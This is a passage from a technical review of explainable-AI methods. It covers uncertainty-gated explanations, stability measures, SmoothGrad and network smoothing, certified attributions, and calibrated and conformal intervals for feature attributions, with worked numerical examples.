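The evidence for images is weaker than it first appears. Mikriukov and colleagues report a correlation of −1.0 between uncertainty and stability for a network that recognises diseased tomato leaves. They calculated it from seven pairs of numbers, the average uncertainty and stability of 100 images at each of seven noise levels. Any two averages that move steadily in opposite directions as noise increases have a rank correlation of −1.0, so this result does not show that the network's more uncertain images have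 less stable explanations, which a gate would rely on. They show individual leaves at both extremes of uncertainty that fit this pattern, but they do not report a test across all 100 images.

### Does low uncertainty mean a faithful explanation?

Mikriukov and colleagues argue that low uncertainty also identifies faithful explanations. They removed the one to five features that SHAP ranked highest, replacing each with its median, and measured the squared change in the prediction's log-odds. The change was much larger for examples with low uncertainty.

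This test gives higher scores to explanations of confident predictions, which tend to have low epistemic uncertainty. Suppose SHAP perfectly ranks the features for two predictions, 0.999 and 0.55, so that removing the top ones brings each prediction to 0.5. The squared change in log-odds is 47.7 for the first and 0.04 for the second, a difference of about 1,200 times, although the explanations are equally good. The test uses log-odds because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly move, but changes in probability would also favour the confident prediction here (0.499 against 0.05). A fairer score would divide the change by the largest one that removing the same number of features could cause in that example.

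The finding that explanations of uncertain examples attribute more to added noise features avoids this problem, because it concerns shares of the attribution rather than its total size. But a forest trained with up to ten noise features for every real one will use some of them, and a faithful explanation should show that. The result may therefore reflect a fault in how the model handles unfamiliar examples rather than a fault in SHAP.

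That distinction matters for the proposal to send uncertain inputs to a more thorough explainer, which the experiments did not test. Using more perturbations reduces sampling error but doesn't determine how a model should behave where it has little data. The proposal also selects inputs by uncertainty about the output, so it would not send models A and B at (1, 1) to the more thorough explainer, because only the explanation is in doubt there. For models without an uncertainty estimate that is quick to compute, the paper substitutes the estimate from a random forest trained on the same data. This worked about as well in the tests, but the forest's uncertainty can be low where the explained model's is high.

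### Choosing the explanation by the kind of uncertainty

A gate based only on epistemic uncertainty has no special response to a dataset like Wine, where much of the uncertainty comes from the labels. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose using aleatoric uncertainty as well. They would refuse to explain predictions with high epistemic uncertainty and tell the user that the model lacks training data. For other predictions, they would give a counterfactual when aleatoric uncertainty is high and an attribution when it is low. Their counterfactual is the nearest training example with a different label.

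In theory, high aleatoric uncertainty occurs where classes overlap, so a small change to the input is enough to reach the other class, while an attribution may be long and unstable. On ten small tabular datasets, higher aleatoric uncertainty was associated with closer counterfactuals, with rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. But uncertainty was measured from each example's seven nearest neighbours. If those neighbours have mixed labels, one with a different label must be close by, so the correlation is almost guaranteed. When a random forest was used to estimate uncertainty instead, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30, and two datasets showed the opposite relationship.

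A counterfactual can be close to the input without being useful. Where classes overlap because the labels are noisy, the nearest example of the other class may differ from the input in ways unrelated to its label. A loan applicant could be told that a slightly different income would have changed the decision when that difference was only chance.

For attributions, Zhu and colleagues measured instability as the largest change in SHAP values relative to the change in the input, over 30 nearby points. After they removed the 30 per cent of examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty, instability correlated positively with aleatoric uncertainty on nine of the ten datasets with the neighbour-based measure. The removal had a large effect on some datasets, such as a small wine dataset (unrelated to the quality scores above), where the correlation rose from −0.31 to 0.52. With the forest-based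 measure, the removal weakened the correlation on five datasets and strengthened it on four. How well the scheme works therefore depends on the choice of uncertainty estimate.

The model in all these comparisons was a seven-nearest-neighbour classifier, whose probabilities change in steps of one-seventh, so the results may not carry over to deep networks. Zhu and colleagues show how many explanations each threshold would reject, and they illustrate the worst case from each of two datasets. One of these cases is a handwritten digit whose counterfactual made no sense. They didn't measure whether rejected explanations were generally worse than accepted ones, and the three-group test by Mikriukov and colleagues is much better evidence on that point.

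### Familiar inputs with unfamiliar perturbations

Gating checks the network's uncertainty only on the original input, but an ordinary photograph becomes unfamiliar once half of it is blacked out. ReCalX adjusts the network's outputs on perturbed inputs, but it uses the same temperature for all perturbations with the same share of missing features, even if the network is far more uncertain on some than on others. An explainer could instead measure the network's uncertainty on each perturbation and rely less on the most uncertain ones. For Shapley values, this would mean changing the weights that define them.

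It is not yet known whether correcting these outputs brings an explanation closer to what the model does or only closer to what the data contain. Experiments on synthetic data could test this. If the experimenters know the true probability of each class given any subset of about ten features, they can compute exact Shapley values for those probabilities and compare them with the values for a trained network before and after recalibration. They could then withhold features from the network in actual use and check whether the Shapley values from before or after recalibration better predict its response. If recalibration brings the values closer to those for the true probabilities but makes them worse at predicting the network's response, it suits scientific questions about the data but not audits of the network. If it improves both, auditors could use it too.

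## Stabilising explanations and what it costs

Correcting a network's outputs on altered inputs does not remove the folds that make its gradients jump, so researchers have tried averaging gradients over nearby inputs and training smoother networks. Some now also prove limits on how much an explanation can change. These remedies often make explanations more stable, but many also change the function that the explanations describe.

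### Measuring stability

Let e(x) be the explanation of x with the model and settings fixed. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, among inputs x′ within a distance r:

L(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change itself, without the division:

S_max(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean over random x′. Researchers often divide both sensitivities by ‖e(x)‖, because otherwise halving every attribution would halve the sensitivity. They can try only a finite number of x′, so the maximum they report may be too low. For explainers with random settings, these measures also include sampling error, as in the stability test of BayesLIME.

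The function g(x) = x + t¹⁰(x)/1,024 is a straight line with a tiny zigzag added. Its gradient is 0 at 0.4999 and 2 at 0.5001. The gradient changes by 2 over a distance of 0.0002, so the ratio for this pair is 10,000.

Rank correlation compares only the order of the features, so rescaling doesn't affect it. But it can change sharply when features are nearly tied. If the attributions go from (0.334, 0.333, 0.332) to (0.332, 0.333, 0.334), no attribution changes by more than 0.002, yet the correlation between the two is −1.

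Stability alone does not make an explainer good. An explainer that returns (3, 2, 1) for every input gets a perfect score on all these measures, with zero for the Lipschitz constant and both sensitivities, and 1 for rank correlation.

### Maps that barely depended on the weights

Some popular methods are close to this. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. They also shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. An explanation that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

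Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. When pixels were ranked by absolute attribution, the maps stayed similar through many layers of randomisation. With signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the input's structure dominates the product. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that 80 per cent of an image's pixels are zero and that two networks have unrelated gradients. Gradient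 times input is zero on every blank pixel for both networks, so those pixels tie for last place when ranked by absolute value. The expected rank correlation is then 0.98 for absolute values and 0 with signs.

The randomisation test can mislead. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful explanation might reasonably keep highlighting some of the same edges, but an explainer that returns fresh random noise on every run passes easily. A sensitivity check would catch that explainer but miss one that always returns the same map, which the randomisation test would catch, so it makes sense to use both. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) applies both to Ra-NEM, a network that learns to rank the input features of another network, and reports that it does well on average sensitivity and passes the randomisation test.

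An explainer can pass both checks without being faithful, so faithfulness needs a separate test. For example, an explainer could use the network's weights as the seed for one random map and return that map for every input. The map would be perfectly stable and would change completely with the weights, but it would not show what drives the output. Møller and colleagues test faithfulness by measuring how quickly the output recovers as they add features in ranked order, although Ra-NEM has an advantage on this test because it is trained to optimise that quantity.

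### SmoothGrad explains a blurred model

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input N times and averages the gradients:

(1/N) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ),  εₖ ~ Normal(0, σ²I)

As N grows, this approaches the expected gradient. The noise does not depend on x, so the derivative can move outside the expectation:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)] = ∇f_σ(x)

Here f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] is a blurred version of f, the model's output averaged over Gaussian noise around x. The step is valid for ReLU networks because they are continuous and x + ε has zero probability of landing on a point where f is not differentiable. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of f_σ, not of f. This gradient is also the slope of the best linear fit to f under the same noise, so SmoothGrad is closely related to LIME.

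For the one-ReLU network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the limit value can be written down exactly. Both features always get the same attribution:

| Noise σ | At (0.5, 0.51) | At (0.5, 0.49) | At (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

With σ = 0.1, the jump at the fold nearly disappears, but neither 0.53 nor 0.47 is the network's slope at either point. With σ = 1, the blur also affects the result at (1, 1), where the plain gradient was already stable.

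Blurring stabilises any network's gradient. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, moving the input by a distance d changes ∇f_σ by at most about 0.8·G·d/σ, because the Gaussian noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap almost completely. Doubling σ halves this bound. The bound applies to the exact average over the noise, but an average of 50 noisy gradients can be far from that value.

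For the repeated tent map t¹⁰ at x = 0.3 with σ = 0.01, the noise covers dozens of the map's pieces, so the slopes of 1,024 and −1,024 cancel and the gradient of the blurred function is practically zero. With 50 samples, SmoothGrad's estimate of this gradient has a standard error of about 145, and reducing that to 1 would take about a million samples. Even the exact value is easy to misread, because zero correctly describes the overall trend although the output depends entirely on x. For g, SmoothGrad's limit is 1, which describes g much better than the 0 or 2 that the plain gradient gives.

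Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reach the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expand it into a series, which in one dimension is

f′ + (σ²/2)·f‴ + (σ⁴/8)·f⁽⁵⁾ + …

and find no smoothing term in it. But the series as a whole is the Taylor expansion of the blurred gradient. If f′(x) = cos(kx), it adds up to e^(−k²σ²/2)·cos(kx), so faster oscillations shrink more, which is exactly what smoothing does.

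Seo and colleagues show that VarGrad, the variance of the noisy gradients, does not depend on the gradient at x. For the linear model f = 5x₁ + x₂, it assigns zero to both features, so a VarGrad map does not show how much each feature contributes.

### Smoothing the network itself

Replacing ReLUs with softplus functions, as Dombrowski and colleagues suggest, is another kind of blurring. For a single unit, softplus with sharpness κ equals the ReLU averaged over logistic noise of scale 1/κ added to the unit's summed input. In a deep network every unit gets its own blur, so the result generally differs from blurring the input. If the replacement is made only to compute explanations, the network being explained differs from the one deployed. A single unit's output can change by up to 0.69/κ, and later layers can amplify the difference. Training with softplus from the start avoids this mismatch.

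Training can also penalise curvature directly, by minimising

loss + ρ‖H(x)‖²

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, H has about 23 billion entries, so one estimates its size from products with random vectors, which cost about as much as a few extra gradients. The penalty needs smooth activations. In a ReLU network H is zero everywhere except on the folds, where it does not exist, so the penalty would be zero for even the most jagged network.

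A curvature penalty reduces accuracy when the task has a real threshold, such as a legal age limit, because the network must then make errors near that threshold. It also doesn't reduce disagreement between retrained networks, because the functions (1 − c)x₁ + c·x₂, which all fit training data with x₁ = x₂, have zero curvature for every value of c. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) cites several methods that use regularisation to make gradient-based explanations more robust, and notes that they lack theoretical guarantees.

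Another approach is to use 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) reports that these networks reach similar accuracy to ordinary ones and do better on two new measures, MeGe and ReCo. MeGe is high when a network that saw an image in training and one that did not produce similar explanations for it. ReCo measures whether explanations differ more when one of the networks misclassifies the image than when both are right. A method that gave every image the same explanation would get a perfect MeGe but could do no better than chance on ReCo, so the two measures together are more informative than sensitivity alone.

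However, these measures concern retraining, and a 1-Lipschitz network can still have an unstable gradient. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) is 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient jumps where the two features are equal. Methods that remove features are safer because they use outputs instead of gradients. With a fixed baseline, a Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs. If the input moves by d, each output of a 1-Lipschitz network changes by at most d, so each Shapley value changes by at most 2d. *On the robustness of removal-based feature attributions* gives theoretical guarantees for these methods under changes to the model as well as the input.

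### Relevance rules and averages

Changing the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can stabilise its explanations without altering the network. The basic rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, which makes it unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. For example, if the contributions are 1.00 and −0.99, they sum to 0.01, so the inputs receive 100 and −99 times the unit's relevance. Changing −0.99 to −0.98 reduces these shares to 50 and −49 times. For ReLU networks without biases, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input, so it also has the gradient's instability.

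Two standard variants of the rule reduce this problem. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the shares are 9.1 and −9.0 before the change and 8.3 and −8.2 after it. But the first pair adds up to only 0.09 of the unit's relevance, and the rest is lost. The γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1 it doubles them, so the shares are 1.98 and −0.98, and they change little when the second contribution changes. They still add up to 1, but the extra weight builds in the assumption that evidence for the output counts for more than evidence against it.

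Transformers need further rules for the products in their attention layers. If an attention weight of 2/3 multiplies a value of 3, the product is 2, but gradient times input credits each factor with the full 2 and so counts the output twice. A rule can treat the attention weight as a constant, which gives all the credit to the value, or split the credit equally between the two. Both choices restore the correct total, but the network alone doesn't determine which one to use.

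Averaging several explainers may be an easier way to gain stability. By the triangle inequality, the average can't be more sensitive than its members are on average, although it may be more sensitive than the least sensitive of them. Lower sensitivity isn't evidence of a better explanation, since averaging any explainer with a constant one halves its sensitivity. The explainers also need a common scale. At (0.5, 0.51), the one-ReLU network has a gradient of 1 in each feature, while its integrated gradients from (0, 0) are about 0.005, so the gradient almost entirely determines a plain average. Averaging makes sense when the explainers estimate the same quantity with different errors, but otherwise it gives a stable mixture of different quantities.

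### What a certificate guarantees

Low sensitivity in a test only shows that nobody found a harmful change, whereas a certificate rules out a whole class of changes. Anani and colleagues certify explanations one pixel at a time. They run the explainer on 100 noisy copies of an image and record which pixels are in the top K per cent each time. A pixel counts as important if it is in the top group with a probability above τ, and as unimportant if it is outside with a probability above τ. For the remaining pixels, the method abstains. No change to the image shorter than

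R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

can then alter the status of a certified pixel, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the probabilities are estimates, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The certificate is rigorous but covers only very small changes. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10, which is the total length of the change over 150,528 colour values. If the values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each value moves by about 0.00026, a fifteenth of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

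Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images. They could certify almost no pixels for most gradient-based methods when attributions were computed at the input layer. LRP and RISE, which averages the network's outputs over many random masks, gave the best balance of stability and localisation. Anani and colleagues did not test LRP on the transformer because extending it was too complex.

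The most stable maps were poor at locating the class they were meant to explain. On ResNet-18, gradients and guided backpropagation at the final layer had very high certification rates because they produced an almost constant grid pattern, which made them close to the constant explainer. When the researchers arranged four photographs in a square and asked for an explanation of one class, these maps pointed to the right photograph no more often than chance. They still did well on deletion, a common test of faithfulness, probably because removing pixels in a grid disrupts the whole image.

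Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use "stable" in a different sense. Their explanation is a selection of features, such as the top quarter, and it is stable if the predicted class stays the same when other features are added to the selection. Selecting everything is trivially stable, as they acknowledge. To obtain a guarantee, they replace the classifier h by an average over random masks s that keep each feature with probability λ:

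f(x) = E[h(x ⊙ s)]

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. Adding a feature to the selection matters only when the mask keeps it, so it changes each class probability by at most λ. The leading class can lose λ and the runner-up can gain λ. The prediction is therefore safe for up to

r = (p_A − p_B)/(2λ)

added features, where p_A and p_B are the two highest probabilities. With a gap of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, r is 2.4, which means two features. The gap can never exceed 1, so λ = 1/8 allows at most four of the 64 patches into which Xue and colleagues divide an image, and any λ above 1/2 guarantees nothing. When they searched for changes that would break the prediction, the radii they found often covered up to half the image, so the guarantee is very conservative.

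Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask instead how often the prediction survives. Their stability rate is the probability that it stays the same when up to r randomly chosen features are added. They estimate the rate by sampling, and

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

samples put the estimate within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1 this is 150 samples, whatever the size of the model or the image. On DebugML, a blog that summarises the work, the selections made by LIME and SHAP for one image look much alike, but their rates for r = 2 are 0.37 and 0.76. ReCalX would not alter these rates, because it never changes the predicted class.

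The same samples can support a stricter-sounding claim. If none of the 150 changes the prediction, we can say with 90 per cent confidence that at most 1.5 per cent of all possible additions would. With 147 unselected patches and r = 2, there are 10,879 possible additions, so about 165 could still change the prediction. An adversary would look for those, and Jin and colleagues caution that their guarantees are statistical, not adversarial.

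| | Anani and colleagues | Xue and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | Status of each certified pixel | Predicted class | Predicted class, at an estimated rate |
| For which changes | Any input change shorter than R | Any r features added to the selection, or removed from the full input outside it | Up to r random features added to the selection |
| Loss of accuracy | None, since the network is unchanged | Grows as λ falls, worst for ResNet50 | None without smoothing |
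| Networks | Four convolutional networks, ViT-B/16 | Vision Transformer, ResNet50, RoBERTa | Vision Transformer, ResNet50, ResNet18, RoBERTa |

Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Transformers lost accuracy more gradually than convolutional networks did, perhaps because their training already involves random masking. The theory shows that smoothing multiplies the effect of any interaction among k features by λᵏ. When each feature is either present or absent, the one-ReLU network's output depends only on the interaction between its two features, so with λ = 1/2 its output at (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.25. Smoothing therefore changes a model that relies on combinations of features more than one that adds up separate effects.

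### Should a faithful explanation be unstable?

There is a simple argument that stabilising explanations is a mistake:

1. A faithful explanation matches what drives the output at the input in question.
2. In some models, what drives the output differs sharply between two nearby inputs.
3. Faithful explanations of those two inputs must therefore differ sharply.
4. An explainer that gives nearly the same explanation for both is unfaithful for at least one of them.

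If the faithful explanations at two inputs are a distance D apart and the explainer's outputs are s apart, its two errors add up to at least D − s. For example, the gradients of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) are 1.41 apart. Smoothing with softplus and κ = 1 brings the explanations within 0.01 of each other, so at least one of them is wrong by about 0.7.

The first premise is weak. As with the noise in saliency maps, what drives the output depends on the size of the change being considered, and few people are interested in the extremely small changes that a gradient describes. A loan applicant wants to know what a rise in income of several hundred pounds would do, not a rise of a fraction of a penny. For a step of 0.1, the output of g always changes by between 0.099 and 0.101, so a slope of 1 is the faithful answer at that scale and the gradient's 0 or 2 is wrong. A stable explanation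 can therefore be more faithful than an unstable one at the scale the user needs.

This reply works for g but not for t¹⁰. For t¹⁰ the coarse answer is zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the feature hardly matters. An auditor may be looking for this kind of erratic behaviour, and smoothing would hide it. The outputs at the noisy inputs can distinguish the two cases. With σ = 0.01, a straight line accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance in g over these inputs and practically none of that in t¹⁰. An explainer could report that percentage next to the attribution with very little extra computation, since it already runs the network on the noisy inputs.

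### Choosing and reporting the scale

If the scale determines which explanation is faithful, someone has to choose it, and the choice can change which feature ranks first. An attribution is therefore incomplete without its scale. In the function x₁ + 2t¹⁰(x₂)/1,024, the slopes are 1 for x₁ and ±2 for x₂, so the plain gradient ranks x₂ as more important. Smoothing with σ = 0.01 reduces the attribution of x₂ to practically zero, so x₁ ranks first.

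Measurement error is a sensible lower limit for the scale of the perturbations, because an explanation that changes when the input varies by less than that depends on noise in the instrument. Another natural choice is the size of change a person could make. Each feature needs its own scale, since age and income have different units. The direction of the change also matters. SmoothGrad's noise, for example, alters every pixel independently, which rarely happens in real photographs.

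Researchers do not yet know how to choose a scale that also works on examples not used to pick it. They could test a range of scales on small changes that occur in real data, such as those between repeated measurements of the same patient or consecutive frames of a video. For each scale, they could measure how well the explanation predicts the resulting change in output. They could then pick the best scale on some of the inputs and try it on new inputs and on retrained networks. If the same scale remained the best, researchers could report it with the explanation. If the best scale varied from input to input, a single map would not be enough, and researchers would have to show how the attribution changes with scale.

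## What it means for an explanation to be calibrated

A stable explanation can still be wrong, and an error bar reliably shows how wrong it may be only if someone has checked the error bar's accuracy. For predictions, this can be done with labels. If a model makes 100 predictions, each with 90 per cent confidence, and 88 are correct, chance could explain the shortfall, but it would not plausibly explain only 70 being correct.

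The same check on explanations would take 100 intervals with a stated confidence of 95 per cent and count how many contain their targets, but these targets cannot be measured. A laboratory can crush a block of concrete to learn its strength, but no instrument measures how much the cement contributed to a network's prediction. Any test of an explanation's calibration therefore needs a substitute for the target, and the substitute determines what the interval means.

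Coverage alone is also too easy to achieve. An explainer that returned the widest possible interval 95% of the time, and an empty one otherwise, would meet a 95% coverage target exactly but be useless. Anyone who reports coverage should therefore also report interval width.

### Four substitutes for the missing answer

Slack and colleagues evaluated BayesLIME using the easiest substitute for ground truth, a longer run of the same explainer. By this standard, 95 per cent intervals are calibrated if, for 95 in 100 comparable inputs, they contain the value the explainer would reach with many more perturbations. Such intervals account only for sampling error.

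An experimenter can instead generate the data from a known rule. A 95 per cent interval should then contain the rule's own attribution in 95 per cent of such tasks. This suits a scientist who wants to learn about the world from a network, and Marx and colleagues built their conformal sets on this idea. But it's a poor test of whether an explainer describes a particular network. Suppose the rule is y = x₁, x₂ always equals x₁, and the network has learned to use only x₂. The correct attribution for that network, (0, 1), would count as a miss, while an explainer that ignored the network and guessed the rule would be counted as correct.

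Planting a mechanism in the network avoids this problem. The experimenter sets the weights by hand, or trains the network to respond to a trigger, and so knows what the network uses. A calibrated 95 per cent interval would contain the network's actual reliance on a feature in 95 per cent of such networks, which is close to what an auditor wants. Someone still has to define reliance. The result also applies only to networks that resemble the planted ones, and a network trained on millions of photographs may not resemble them.

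Anyone can measure the effect of an intervention, such as blanking out a feature, on the network they want to explain. 95 per cent intervals are then calibrated if they contain the measured change in output for 95 per cent of such interventions. But intervals that pass this test with black patches may fail with blurred ones, and the test does not show what would happen to real concrete made with less cement.

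### How conformal prediction sets the width

*Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects* (2023) describes the common "split" version of conformal prediction in a field with a similar shortage of known answers, since no patient can both take a drug and not take it. The steps are:

1. Set aside n calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. For each case, compute a score, such as the absolute difference between the estimate and the known answer.
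3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired coverage.
4. Add and subtract that score from each new estimate.

Suppose a quick explainer uses 100 perturbations, and a long run provides reference attributions for nine calibration inputs. The quick explainer's errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.20. For 80 per cent coverage, the margin is the eighth-smallest error, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, and that error is 0.08. If the quick explainer gives a new input an attribution of 0.31, the interval is 0.23 to 0.39. Coverage of 95 per cent would need at least 19 calibration inputs.

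The method works because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. This requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, as it is when all are random draws from the same source. The argument fails if the calibration inputs lie where the network is almost linear and the new one lies near a fold. It also fails if the calibration answers are wrong, because the calibration errors are then wrong too.

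Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average case. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) points out that 90 per cent coverage over all patients need not mean 90 per cent among patients over 50, or in a population with a different mix of ages. Explanations could have the same problem, with good coverage on simple images hiding poor coverage on cluttered ones. Calibrating each group separately fixes this for groups chosen in advance. But as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* notes, each group then has fewer calibration cases, which makes its coverage more variable.

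### Calibrated Explanations

The best-known method with "calibrated" in its name comes from Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*. It first calibrates the model and then explains the calibrated probabilities. The calibration uses a Venn–Abers predictor, a relative of conformal prediction for problems with two classes. This predictor fits a step function that never decreases and that converts the model's scores into probabilities. It fits the function twice, once as if the new case had label 0 and once as if it had label 1, which gives two probabilities, p₀ and p₁. The narrower the gap between them, the less the unknown label matters. The single best estimate is

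p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

To find the weight of a feature, the method changes that feature and leaves the others alone. A categorical feature takes each of its other possible values in turn. A numerical feature takes three typical values from the other side of a nearby threshold. The weight is p minus the average calibrated probability p′ after the change, and its interval runs from

p − average p′₁ to p − average p′₀

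For example, suppose a patient's interval is 0.55 to 0.65, so p is 0.59. After the change, the interval is 0.40 to 0.50 and p′ is 0.45. The feature's weight is therefore 0.14, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.19.

In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a calibrated probability of diabetes of about 0.6. A glucose level above 106.5 contributes 0.11 towards diabetes, while the patient's age and number of pregnancies each contribute about 0.07 against it. The interval for blood pressure includes zero, so it isn't clear that blood pressure matters.

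*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version that alters the calibration data once in advance instead of altering every new input. On 25 datasets, this cut the average time per explanation from 0.220 to 0.002 seconds. The weights are still differences between calibrated predictions, but they no longer come with a threshold that shows when they apply.

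### Do the intervals cover the weights?

They do not come with any such guarantee, and there are several reasons why the guarantee for predictions doesn't carry over.

Even for predictions, calibration is guaranteed only for whichever of the two probabilities, p₀ or p₁, used the correct label. The interval between them may not contain an individual patient's true probability, although Löfström and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that it "must contain the true probability". Suppose a model gives 99 calibration patients and one new patient the same score, and 49 of the 99 are ill. The interval is then 0.49 to 0.50, which describes the group very well, but the new patient's own risk could be 0.05 or 0.95.

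The feature weights also depend on predictions for patients who don't exist. Someone with the same age, weight and blood pressure but a much lower glucose level is not a random draw from the population that supplied the calibration data. The exchangeability assumption therefore fails for p′, and there is no label to check it against.

The formula also treats p as exact, which leaves out one of the two sources of error. In the example with a weight of 0.14, letting p vary over its own interval as well would widen the weight's interval from 0.09–0.19 to 0.05–0.25. This may overstate the uncertainty, because errors in p and p′ could partly cancel.

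The 2023 experiments measured how much the weight of the most influential feature varied, not coverage. Repeated runs on the same model gave practically identical weights, which is an advantage over LIME. After retraining and recalibration, the variance on the diabetes data was 0.017 for one type of model and 0.015 for the other, or standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.12. Both are slightly more than the glucose weight in the example. Löfström and colleagues call the method fairly robust because the models' own probabilities varied about as much. That comparison is fair, but with this much variation, a weight of 0.11 could easily disappear after retraining.

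*Calibrated interval semantics*, part of the developers' documentation, says that intervals on explanations "should not be promoted as formal per-feature coverage guarantees" without a specific proof. The method does provide a precisely defined weight, computed from probabilities that are calibrated for ordinary inputs.

### Other conformal work on attributions

Several other methods do have a guarantee, but it is easy to mistake what it covers. *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression* (Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues, 2023) trains a model that takes little compute to imitate the output of an explainer such as SHAP, and puts conformal intervals around the imitation. The intervals are calibrated against SHAP's own output, so they don't measure any error in SHAP itself. A follow-up, *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*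 (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024), estimates how good the approximation is for a whole explanation.

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023), which introduced InfoSHAP, applies conformal prediction to the Shapley values themselves. The resulting band contains a feature's Shapley value for a new input with a chosen probability. It shows how the value varies between inputs, not how uncertain any single value is. For example, if f(x) = x₁, the baseline is 0 and x₁ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, every Shapley value is known exactly, but a 90 per cent band would still run from about 0.05 to 0.95.

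*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) puts intervals on the importance of whole types of input, such as text or images, with guarantees that adapt to the input. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) computes intervals without retraining and checks whether they are longer where attributions vary more between models retrained on resampled data. This check uses correlation, so shrinking every interval to a tenth of its length would not change the result. It can show which attributions are less certain than others, but not whether any interval is wide enough.

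Other papers explain conformal predictions instead of calibrating explanations. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) divides the width of a conformal interval among the features, and *Explaining Set-Valued Predictions* (2025) uses SHAP to explain the p-values that determine which classes a conformal classifier includes in its prediction set. Both explain calibrated predictions, but neither provides error bars for its attributions.

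### A survey of 46 papers

*Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers that build uncertainty into explanations, found in searches that ended in April 2025. The three main approaches it identifies are Bayesian, Monte Carlo and conformal. In its count, 17 papers are Bayesian, 6 use Monte Carlo dropout and 7 use calibration methods. It also reports a shift towards calibration from 2024 onwards, when 8 of 28 papers focused on it.

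The trend is plausible, but the counts behind it are unreliable. The survey counts eight recent papers on calibration but only seven in total, so the two counts must define calibration differently. It also gives some totals out of 47 instead of 46. Members of the survey team co-wrote five of the 28 recent papers, four on Calibrated Explanations and one on a related conformal method, so some of the trend may reflect the output of one research group.

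The survey's criticism of how researchers evaluate these methods is more important. Most papers judge explanations indirectly, through the model's accuracy or how much the explanations vary, and they report coverage, calibration and stability inconsistently. Löfström and colleagues want all three reported alongside faithfulness. To make results comparable, papers would also have to state the coverage target, because 95 per cent coverage of a longer LIME run and 95 per cent coverage of the best model's explanation differ greatly in how hard they are to achieve.

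### Explanations as forecasts

Of the four substitutes, only measured interventions provide plentiful answers about the network in use. This suggests treating an explanation as a forecast. The explanation first gives an interval for how much the output will drop if a set of features is removed. Researchers then remove the features, measure the drop and score the forecast. For an attribution, the natural forecast is the sum of the removed features' attribution scores.

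In the one-ReLU network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), removing x₁, x₂ or both reduces the output by 1. No additive attribution can forecast all three drops exactly, because each feature would need a score of 1 and the two scores would have to add up to 1. The intervals therefore have to allow for some forecast error.

Statisticians have a standard score for intervals, which penalises both width and misses:

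width + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside)

For 95 per cent intervals, 2/α is 40, so a miss costs far more than a little extra width. Averaged over the three interventions, with lower scores better, the results are:

| Attribution of each feature | Half-width | Results inside the interval | Average score |
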